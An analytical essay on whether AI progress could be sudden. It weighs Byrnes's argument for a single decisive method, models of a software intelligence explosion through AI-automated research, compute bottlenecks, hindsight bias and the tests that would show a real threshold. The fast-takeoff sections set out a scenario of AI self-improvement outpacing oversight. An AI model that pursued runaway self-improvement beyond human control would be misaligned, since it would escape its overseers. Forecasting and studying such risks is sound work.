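AI has no close equivalent of a mass extinction, but removing an obstacle that holds back many methods at once, such as a chip shortage, could have a similar effect. If gw's account of OpenAI's pretraining is right, something like this happened on a small scale in 2026, when the company fixed a problem and applied two years of accumulated research.

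A confluence of innovations can also be abrupt, depending on how its parts combine. Suppose a system has five parts, four that work 90% of the time and one that works 1% of the time. If the system succeeds only when every part works, and the parts fail independently, its success rate is 0.9⁴ × 0.01, or about 0.7%. Improving the weak part to 90% raises the success rate to 59%, a 90-fold gain. If each part instead did a fifth of the work by itself, the same improvement would raise the share of work completed from 72% to 90%.

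In the first system, people would probably call the last improvement the breakthrough, but it had such a large effect only because the other four parts already worked. A forecaster who tested each part separately could have predicted the jump, as Grace observed of long-range rockets. Someone who tested only the whole system would have seen almost no sign of it beforehand. Evidence that success usually has several causes is therefore compatible with both gradual and sudden change.

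### Byrnes's case for one decisive method

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that a single method could still be decisive. He reasons that the human brain's learning method has to be simple enough for a fairly small genome to specify, yet it has let people farm, do science and build rockets without any change to the basic design. He infers that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which he thinks language models lack. In his view, they get most of their power by imitating human text, which quickly takes them to what people already know but not far beyond it.

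A more brain-like system would have to work most things out for itself. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far past it. For years, language models might be better than a brain-like system at everything it could do, so few people would pay attention to it. But once it could reach human-level understanding, more training and a few improvements should take it further.

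Byrnes guesses that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, over at most about two years. By his account, the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a forecast based on language models.

Byrnes also expects the new method to need so little compute that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system. Its developers would then need little outside money, so they would have little reason to release a product early. Superintelligence could arrive in a world much like today's, without economic output first doubling over four years. Byrnes thinks this wouldn't require AI to improve itself, because few steps would remain.

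Gradualists such as Christiano reply that researchers look hard for valuable methods, find crude versions early and improve them step by step. Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely come many years later than they could have, but he gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unsolved despite a $1 million prize. A proof found with AI followed in November 2026, 167 years after Riemann stated the problem. This fits his point that people can search hard for something for a long time without finding it.

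Other recent progress fits Byrnes's argument less well. He expected language models to remain ordinary research aids, comparable to a search engine, but they have since produced important results in mathematics. If they also contribute heavily to AI research, they could help find the new method, and the method would appear in a world they had already changed. Byrnes answers that it matters little who discovers the method, because the dangerous period begins afterwards.

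A second reply is that speed, size and copying could compensate for a weak method early on, so that AI passes through human level gradually. Byrnes answers that this would require an obstacle that lets the method look impressive but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot think of one. His inability to name one is limited evidence, because nobody has built such a system and seen what obstacles arise.

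The Transformer did run into obstacles of this kind. It was impressive in 2017 but needed years of more compute, better data and new training methods to become what it is now. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes argues that language models needed this long series of improvements because they depend on data and compute, a dependence that a brain-like method would not share. He may be right, but then the history of language models is weak evidence about his scenario, and his main evidence is the brain, which is a single case.

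One commenter on Byrnes's post also argues that a simple method can still take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but developing them took many years of research. The commenter adds that developers might combine the new method with language models, which would make incomplete versions useful sooner and slow the takeoff.

The biological cases provide little evidence about whether a simple core exists, but they are more relevant to how quickly it would work well. The first bacteria to feed on citrate could barely grow on it until a later mutation, and insects became much more diverse only after some could fold their wings. A brain-like method might need similar additions. Engineers could make each one in weeks, whereas the bacteria took thousands of generations and the insects took millions of years. Byrnes's two years are therefore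 possible, but a short description of the core doesn't guarantee them.

### When AI improves AI

AI could also take off without any decisive method if AI systems automate AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines whether this could happen with a fixed number of chips.

A simple model of the process needs only two assumptions. The first is that research capacity equals the level of software, *S*, because better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, or better ones. The second is that software depends on all the research done so far, *R*, raised to a power *r*:

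d*R*/d*t* = *S*

*S* = *R*^*r*

Doubling *R* multiplies *S* by 2^*r*, so *r* is the number of times software doubles whenever cumulative research doubles. Combining the equations gives d*R*/d*t* = *R*^*r*, and the growth rate of software is then

(d*S*/d*t*)/*S* = *r* × *R*^(*r* − 1)

This rate rises as research accumulates if *r* is greater than 1, stays constant if *r* is exactly 1, and falls if *r* is less than 1.

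For *r* = 2, starting from *R* = 1, the solution is *S* = 1/(1 − *t*)², which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. For *r* = ½, the solution is *S* = 1 + *t*/2, so software improves at a constant rate. The table scales time so that the first doubling takes one month in each case.

| Improvement in software | Months needed if *r* = ½ | If *r* = 1 | If *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4-fold | 3 | 2 | 1.7 |
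| 8-fold | 7 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 16-fold | 15 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 1,024-fold | 1,023 | 10 | 3.3 |

With *r* = ½, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the tenth is complete after 85 years. With *r* = 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and the model reaches infinity after 3.4 months. Real software can't do that, because any fixed set of chips has some best possible software. So *r* must eventually fall to zero, but nobody knows how much improvement would come first.

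Whether *r* is above or below 1 makes little difference at first. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, *r* is 0.7 and the first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, yet software improves 32-fold in 300 days. They consider this roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement of leading AI systems from software and hardware combined.

The curve for *r* = 2 has no jump, so this route leads to an acceleration, though it could still count as a discontinuity relative to the old trend. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency had been doubling about every six months. Ten doublings in 3.3 months would put software almost five years ahead of that trend, and in the model the next ten would take only about three more days.

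### How large is *r*?

Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research that went into it. For example, the efficiency of algorithms in general on large problems grew by about 28% a year in the median case. Measures of research effort, such as employment in programming, grew by about 7%, which gives an *r* of 4. Eth and Davidson collect estimates from several fields, most of them from Epoch AI.

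| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for finding optimal plans) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by use of data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles called satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to current AI, and its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson guess that the true value for AI is between about 1 and 4, after raising the estimates to include improvements made after training and gains in what AI can do. Both adjustments are rough, and both make an explosion more likely. The number of researchers is also a crude measure of research, since it leaves out changes in their skill and compute.

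Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break the feedback loop into three links and multiply their strengths. The first is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. They put this at 1, because both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) adds to research effort. The third is how many points better algorithms add, which they put at 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The loop sustains its own acceleration if

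1 × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

so each point must add about 15% to research effort.

Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's public models gained 16 points on the index. Its staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Each point therefore added roughly 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is about 60% of the required strength. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But they also expect the gain per point to grow as models improve. Anthropic's staff now report a roughly twelvefold gain from internal models, but those models presumably score higher on the index too.

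The result also depends a lot on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite a higher estimate from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which is tenfold a year for all software progress combined. Using it in place of a tripling would raise the first link to ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1. The threshold would then fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. But research effort may recently have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation is useful for identifying what companies would need to measure, but it can't yet be used to determine whether the loop is strong enough.

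Even a loop that passes the test might not stay above the threshold. Suppose training spends half its compute on each of two processes and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times as efficient reduces the total compute needed to 55% of the original amount, and making it 100 times as efficient reduces the total to 50.5%. No further progress on that process can bring the total below half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process too.

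They cite an experiment by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run cost a few thousand dollars. Human researchers progressed more steadily, at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

### Can software improve quickly without more compute?

A shortage of chips for experiments could weaken the loop. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's simple model, discoveries grow with the square root of labour when compute stays fixed. The first equation above then becomes

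d*R*/d*t* = √*S* = *R*^(*r*/2)

and growth accelerates only if *r* is greater than 2. Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 lies on both sides of that threshold.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given kind, and the threshold goes back to 1. OpenAI also predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so researchers can learn about large systems from small experiments. But this works only if they can keep learning from small models as the best models grow. Training time also limits the pace of progress. If each new model takes three months to train, software efficiency can't double every few days until someone shortens the training.

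METR's findings at Anthropic provide some evidence on whether compute is a bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reasons that AI labour could not have doubled the pace of progress if a shortage of experiments already tightly limited research. He therefore rejects the strictest versions of the bottleneck argument, but thinks compute could still become limiting later. His inference depends on METR's attribution of the acceleration to AI, which others dispute. Davidson also expects AI progress to become two to three times as fast after full automation, even if the feedback loop is too weak to accelerate it further.

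Another objection is that algorithmic advances may depend on increasing the size of the largest training run. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If much of the benefit of methods like the Transformer comes from growing compute, past estimates of *r* are too high for a world where compute stays fixed.

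The size of this error depends on how researchers measured progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses results from Gundlach and colleagues to compare progress with and without growth in compute. Algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but it would have doubled about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Using the second figure instead of the first would cut an estimate of *r* by almost half, for example from 1.4 to about 0.75. Most of the progress at the fixed scale came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, a single change that may not be repeated.

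Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that the error exists but argues that it is small when companies compare each model with a recent one. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient, but this comparison is made at the larger scale. If the company had used the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the old methods might have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, which would make the new methods 2.5 times as efficient at the smaller scale.

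Because *r* is a ratio of growth rates, the correction multiplies it by ln(2.5)/ln(3.33), or about 0.76. An *r* of 2 would fall to about 1.5, still well above the threshold, but an *r* of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9. So even an error that Davidson considers small could decide the outcome if *r* is close to 1. His argument also applies to comparisons over a year or so, but Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms triple in efficiency each year, which comes from models released over more than a decade, a period in which compute grew enormously.

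Dependence on scale could also make an explosion more likely. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute opens up methods that had little benefit before. If AI automates research only after compute has grown much further, it may find more unexplored improvements than past rates imply.

Another possibility, raised by Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers found methods that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute were fixed, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, and that search could find more than past progress suggests. Experts still disagree widely on whether something would block the feedback loop, according to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

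### How laboratories differ from lineages

AI researchers look for improvements deliberately, whereas mutations arise regardless of what a species needs. Deliberate search should shorten lags and break many potential jumps into smaller steps, at least for abilities that developers value and can measure. This favours gradual progress. But it can also bring the final step sooner, because once researchers know which part is missing, many can work on it at once.

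Companies also copy one another as AI researchers publish papers and change jobs, whereas a useful trait mostly stays in the lineage where it evolved, except in groups such as bacteria that often exchange genes. Copying may be why Anthropic's capability trend steepened some time after OpenAI's. It keeps one company from staying far ahead as easily, but lets the industry advance faster. It would do little to prevent a large lead in Byrnes's scenario, where the first developer might need only months.

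Innovations are also easier to combine in AI than in evolution. If ten isolated lineages each evolve a different useful trait, no species has more than one of them. Ten laboratories that share their methods could put all ten into one system, which would contain 45 pairs of methods that might work better together. A confluence that took bromeliads millions of years could therefore happen quickly in AI, which points towards faster and perhaps more abrupt change. The effect is limited because methods often overlap, as the parts of the modern Transformer did in Gundlach and colleagues' tests.

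None of the traits in the biological cases sped up evolution's search for the next trait in the way that AI could speed up AI research. Radiations also tend to slow down as species fill the available ways of life. AI research must eventually run into limits too, but we can't tell from the biological cases how far away those limits are. The rarity of runaway change in those cases is therefore only weak evidence against runaway self-improvement in AI.

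Finally, species counts and tests of AI measure different things. A test based on diversification would miss human intelligence, the evolutionary case that forecasters care about most. A trait that fails such a test may still have greatly increased what animals could do, so its failure is weaker evidence against sudden gains in AI ability. Passing the test is also weaker evidence for such gains, because a trait can add species without adding abilities. Nectar spurs, for example, may have helped columbines split into more species without making any of them more capable than its ancestors.

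## Which evidence separates a real threshold from a story told afterwards?

The strongest evidence for a threshold is a prediction written down before anyone knew the outcome. But most claims about key innovations and AI breakthroughs come from people who already know what happened. Psychologists have found that knowing the outcome changes how likely an event seems and which earlier facts seem important.

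### How knowing the outcome changes judgement

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, the students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then gave probabilities for four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the war had ended, but each group was given a different ending, so at least three of the four endings were false.

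In all 24 comparisons, across four events, students who had read an ending gave it a higher average probability than students who had read no ending. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. For example, one group that read of a British victory gave it an average probability of 57%, compared with 34% among students who read no ending. Reading an ending roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was largest for endings that had seemed unlikely.

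The ending also changed which facts students thought were relevant. The description mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who read that the British won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for those who read that the Gurkhas won. A biologist who knows that there are 11,000 species of bird may overrate the importance of a Jurassic dinosaur's feathers for the same reason.

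Trying to ignore the ending hardly helped. In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the ending, and the average increase was still 9.2 points. In the third, students guessed what others who had not read an ending would say, and the increase was 8.7 points.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the experiment and two failures. The successful attempt had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a pooled effect of only 0.12. The two failures may not be independent, since both studies added questions about depression and reported the main result in nearly the same words.

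The wider literature supports a modest effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a random person who knows the outcome will rate it as more likely than a random person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), reported a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations.

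Hindsight bias is also hard to remove. Guilbault and colleagues found that the effect was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it, and *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people about it has no discernible effect. The review suggests that helping people reconstruct their earlier perspective might work. For future AI breakthroughs, it is easier to record that perspective now.

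### What nobody could have written at the time

The philosopher Arthur Danto described a limit on foresight that would remain even if people had no bias. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens as soon as it happens, and writes it down. In 1618 the Chronicler could record that rebels in Prague threw officials out of a window, but not that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody knew how long the war would last. Danto called a description that refers to later events a narrative sentence.

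If a key innovation is defined as a trait that raised a lineage's rate of diversification, then "a key innovation appeared" is a narrative sentence, meaning one that describes an event in terms of what happened later. An observer in the Jurassic could have described every feather without knowing that its owner's descendants would include 11,000 living species. In AI, people often use "breakthrough" in the same way, to describe a result in terms of what followed it.

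Northcott (2026), in *What did Danto show?*, accepts this argument but thinks it has little practical importance, since everyone already knows that an explanation must wait until the outcome is decided. He adds that an explanation may also be delayed because people lack the necessary concept. In 1831 Charles Darwin searched a Welsh valley for fossils and overlooked the marks of glaciers all around him. Old training records may likewise contain signs of an ability that nobody had thought to look for.

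Forecasters can avoid much of the hindsight problem by making claims that don't depend on what happens later. For example, somebody could test the claim "networks with fewer than three layers cannot learn this task" the same day it was made. Nobody could find evidence beforehand for a claim that makes sense only after a later success, such as "this method is the breakthrough."

### Six kinds of evidence

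The table ranks six kinds of evidence, from strongest to weakest, by how well they distinguish a real threshold from a story told afterwards. The order is a judgement, and it assumes that researchers carry out each test well.

| Evidence | If the threshold is real | If it is only a story | How the test can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction recorded in advance | The change arrives where the forecast put it and is about as large | The forecast does no better than extending the old trend | The wording is vague, or people remember only the successful forecasts |
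| Repeated independent origins | Most lineages or laboratories change soon after they acquire the trait | Few of them change, or they change at unrelated times | Laboratories copy each other, or researchers overlook origins that led nowhere |
| Removal or replay | The change becomes rarer, smaller or later without the supposed cause | The change happens anyway | Other parts have come to depend on the removed one, or there are too few reruns |
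| Demonstrated mechanism | Crossing the point has a disproportionate effect that researchers can trace | The trait is useful, but nothing about it explains so large an effect | Researchers can find a plausible use for almost any conspicuous trait |
| Timing | The cause comes shortly before the change, or something else explains the lag | The cause often comes much too early, or too late | Other things changed at the same time, or the dates are poor |
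| A broken trend alone | The pace changes sharply at one point | A smoothly accelerating curve fits about as well | The break depends on the measure or the starting year, and its cause is unknown |

Predictions recorded in advance are the strongest evidence because nobody can adjust them to fit the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) illustrates this with a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person sees the results of 99 coin tosses and then predicts the hundredth. Another predicts all 100 in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person's final prediction more, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so that person probably has a reliable method.

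Not everyone thinks it matters whether a hypothesis came before the evidence. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought people who make predictions usually have better reasons for them, and that those reasons provide the support. The philosopher Colin Howson gave an example in which a hypothesis built to fit the data is sound. If someone draws many tickets from an urn and a third of them are black, it is reasonable to conclude that about a third of the tickets in the urn are black.

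But the urn hypothesis has only one adjustable number, while someone explaining a radiation or a jump in AI can choose the trait, the measure, the starting date and the permitted lag. Outsiders can rarely tell how many combinations the person tried. Even if Keynes is right, a recorded prediction is useful because it stops the person from adjusting these choices to fit the outcome.

A prediction can come true for the wrong reason. Someone who forecast the faster progress of 2024 because they expected better pretraining would have got the date right but the cause wrong. Comparing repeated origins of an innovation, or removing it from a system, is a better way to identify causes. Repeated origins are the stronger evidence of the two because the whole background varies between them, whereas removing a part from one finished system may show only that the other parts now depend on it. Still, the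 replays of Lenski's bacteria are better evidence than two AI companies that watched each other, since the companies' results may not be independent.

Timing is more useful for rejecting a claim than for supporting it. A trait that appeared 30 million years before a burst is unlikely to have triggered it alone, but a trait that appeared just before the burst may be only one of many things that changed then. Dates can also be too imprecise to help. *Approaches to Macroevolution* points out that the longer the unbranched stretch of the evolutionary tree on which a trait arose, the less precisely biologists can link it to a burst. In AI, a model's release date may be months after its developers began using a new method.

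### Counting the same evidence twice

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine evidence of different strengths. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if the threshold is real divided by its probability if it is not. For two independent pieces of evidence,

new odds = old odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

In this made-up example, a forecaster starts out 10% confident that a new training method crossed a threshold, which is odds of 1 to 9. Soon after a laboratory adopts the method, an index of AI ability begins to rise faster. The forecaster thinks this had an 80% chance of happening if the threshold is real and a 20% chance if it is not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds become 4 to 9, or about 31%.

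Next, a removal study finds that most of the gain disappears without the method. The forecaster gives this result a 60% chance if the threshold is real and 20% if it is not. That ratio of 3 raises the odds to 12 to 9, or a 57% probability that the threshold is real.

A second index then shows the same break. Suppose it scores the same models on many of the same tests, so that once the first index has shown a break, the second will probably show one too, whatever the cause. If the chance of that is 95% with a real threshold and 85% without one, the ratio is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, and the forecaster should then be 60% confident. Multiplying by 4 again would give odds of 48 to 9, or 84%, which is too high because it treats the second index as independent evidence.

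In experiments, Enke and Zimmermann (2019, *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*) found that many people count reports from a shared source as independent evidence, even though most have the mathematical skills to avoid this. Drawing their attention to the shared source changed their beliefs substantially. AI forecasters have many opportunities to double-count, since one measurement can reach them through a company's post, two newsletters and a news report.

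Hindsight can distort the ratios as well. Suppose that before the break, the forecaster would have put its probability at 50% if there were a threshold and 20% if there were not, a ratio of 2.5. If knowing about the break doubles the odds in the first case, as in Fischhoff's experiment, 50% becomes 67% and the ratio rises to 3.3. If it doubles the odds in both cases, 20% also becomes 33% and the ratio falls to 2. Hindsight bias therefore strengthens the case for a threshold only when it mainly raises the estimate that assumes one.

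### Three claims compared

The claim that throat jaws set off the diversification of wrasses looks like a story told afterwards. The jaws evolved about 30 million years before the family's largest acceleration in diversification, and there is no sign of the early burst that the claim predicts. Such jaws evolved repeatedly in fishes, but comparing those cases doesn't support the claim either. *Approaches to Macroevolution* notes that the jaws accompany prolific diversification in some groups but not others.

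The Transformer was very probably a major cause of progress, but the evidence does not show a threshold. Its measured advantage over the older LSTM grew steadily with compute.

Reasoning training coincided with a real increase in the pace of progress, but the data that Epoch AI examined fit a smooth acceleration almost as well as a sharp break, and other changes arrived at about the same time. The most useful missing evidence would be an experiment on one large pretrained model that separately varied the amount of reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning the model could do before answering. There is good evidence that something after pretraining caused the break, but the claim that reasoning training crossed a threshold remains a hypothesis until someone publishes such an experiment.

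### Tests to prepare before the next breakthrough

Some AI developers already register forecasts. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that Marin, a laboratory that trains language models in public, predicted a pretraining loss of 2.252 before starting a run of 10²³ operations. The final loss was slightly lower.

Anyone forecasting a threshold would have to state how far results will depart from the existing trend and what would count as failure. For example, a forecaster could write that models trained with a certain method will solve at least 60% of a fixed test by June 2027, compared with 35% if the existing trend continues, and that anything below 45% will count against the claim. A public register should keep every forecast, so that nobody can publish ten and later mention only the one that came true.

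Developers could also publish removal studies at several scales. The made-up compute-equivalent gains below show why one scale is not enough.

| Compute used by the new method (operations) | Constant gain | Steadily growing gain | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10¹⁹ | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 10²⁰ | 3 | 6 | 1.1 |
| 10²¹ | 3 | 12 | 12 |

Researchers could not distinguish the constant gain from the growing one in a study at 10¹⁹ operations, or the growing gain from the threshold in a study at 10²¹. They would also need to tune the old and new methods equally well and repeat runs with different random seeds. Adding the new method to the old system, as well as removing it from the new one, would help show whether its value depends on the other parts.

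With adoption dates, researchers could compare laboratories. Suppose a laboratory's trend steepens once in a two-year period, and the break is equally likely to fall in any month. The chance that it falls in the three months after the laboratory adopts a method is 1/8. The chance that this happens at all four of four independent laboratories is 1/8⁴, or 1 in 4,096. The test would be much weaker if all four adopted the method at once, because anything else that happened in those months could explain the breaks. Before anyone knew where the trend had bent, laboratories would also have to record when they first used the method at large scale.

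We need records of failed ideas to find out how often promising methods succeed. Suppose all five famous breakthroughs in a field were simple methods that looked better with more compute. If 95 forgotten ideas had looked equally promising, only 5% of such ideas became breakthroughs, so these traits alone would be a poor way to recognise the next one. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2017) found that many participants in experiments on this kind of problem failed to allow for evidence they could not see.

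Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* is a small example of such a record. One entry covers a method for carrying training settings from small models to larger ones, which the team judged "not worth it compared to our heuristic version". In another, storing numbers in eight bits made training much faster on suitable chips, but might slow the fall in loss after the early stages. Entries like these should also include the scale of the experiment.

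### Measuring the whole field

We can also avoid looking only at successes by following a complete series of results and checking whether its pace changes. METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, did this in August for software vulnerabilities, mathematics and algorithms. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain.

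Reported vulnerabilities increased sharply. The data-transfer program cURL had 9 in all of 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. OpenSSL, a library for encrypting data, went from 6 to 39 by early August. But these counts also depend on how hard people search, and METR suggests that much higher spending on the search could explain the increase. The number of known vulnerabilities that attackers had used rose by only 10% in the first half of 2026, according to a security company's figures, while the number of all reported vulnerabilities rose by 45%. Attacks can come months or years after a vulnerability becomes public, so the gap may narrow.

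In mathematics, METR used lists of open problems that others had compiled, some long before modern AI. AI had helped solve three listed problems or parts of problems in 2026, which METR considered weak evidence of an acceleration. The evidence became stronger in November with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on three of those lists.

The gap between announcements and results was largest for algorithms. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported using AI to beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. Yet METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running series, which included chess software and a contest to train a small language model quickly. Laboratories may have kept their best discoveries secret.

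One of the seven series was the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size. The best proven upper bound had fallen from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3713 in 2024. In October 2026 OpenAI published a much faster method, and in November it released a proof that the exponent is exactly 2.25.

METR had included this series in August, before the jump, so it can't have chosen the measure to fit the jump. But the size of the jump depends on which earlier trend it is compared with. At the average pace since 1969, the improvement would have taken about 15 years instead of two, a discontinuity of 13 years. At the pace since 2010, it would have taken about 700 years. The series also can't show whether a lasting acceleration followed, because the record has reached 9/4, the lowest possible value.
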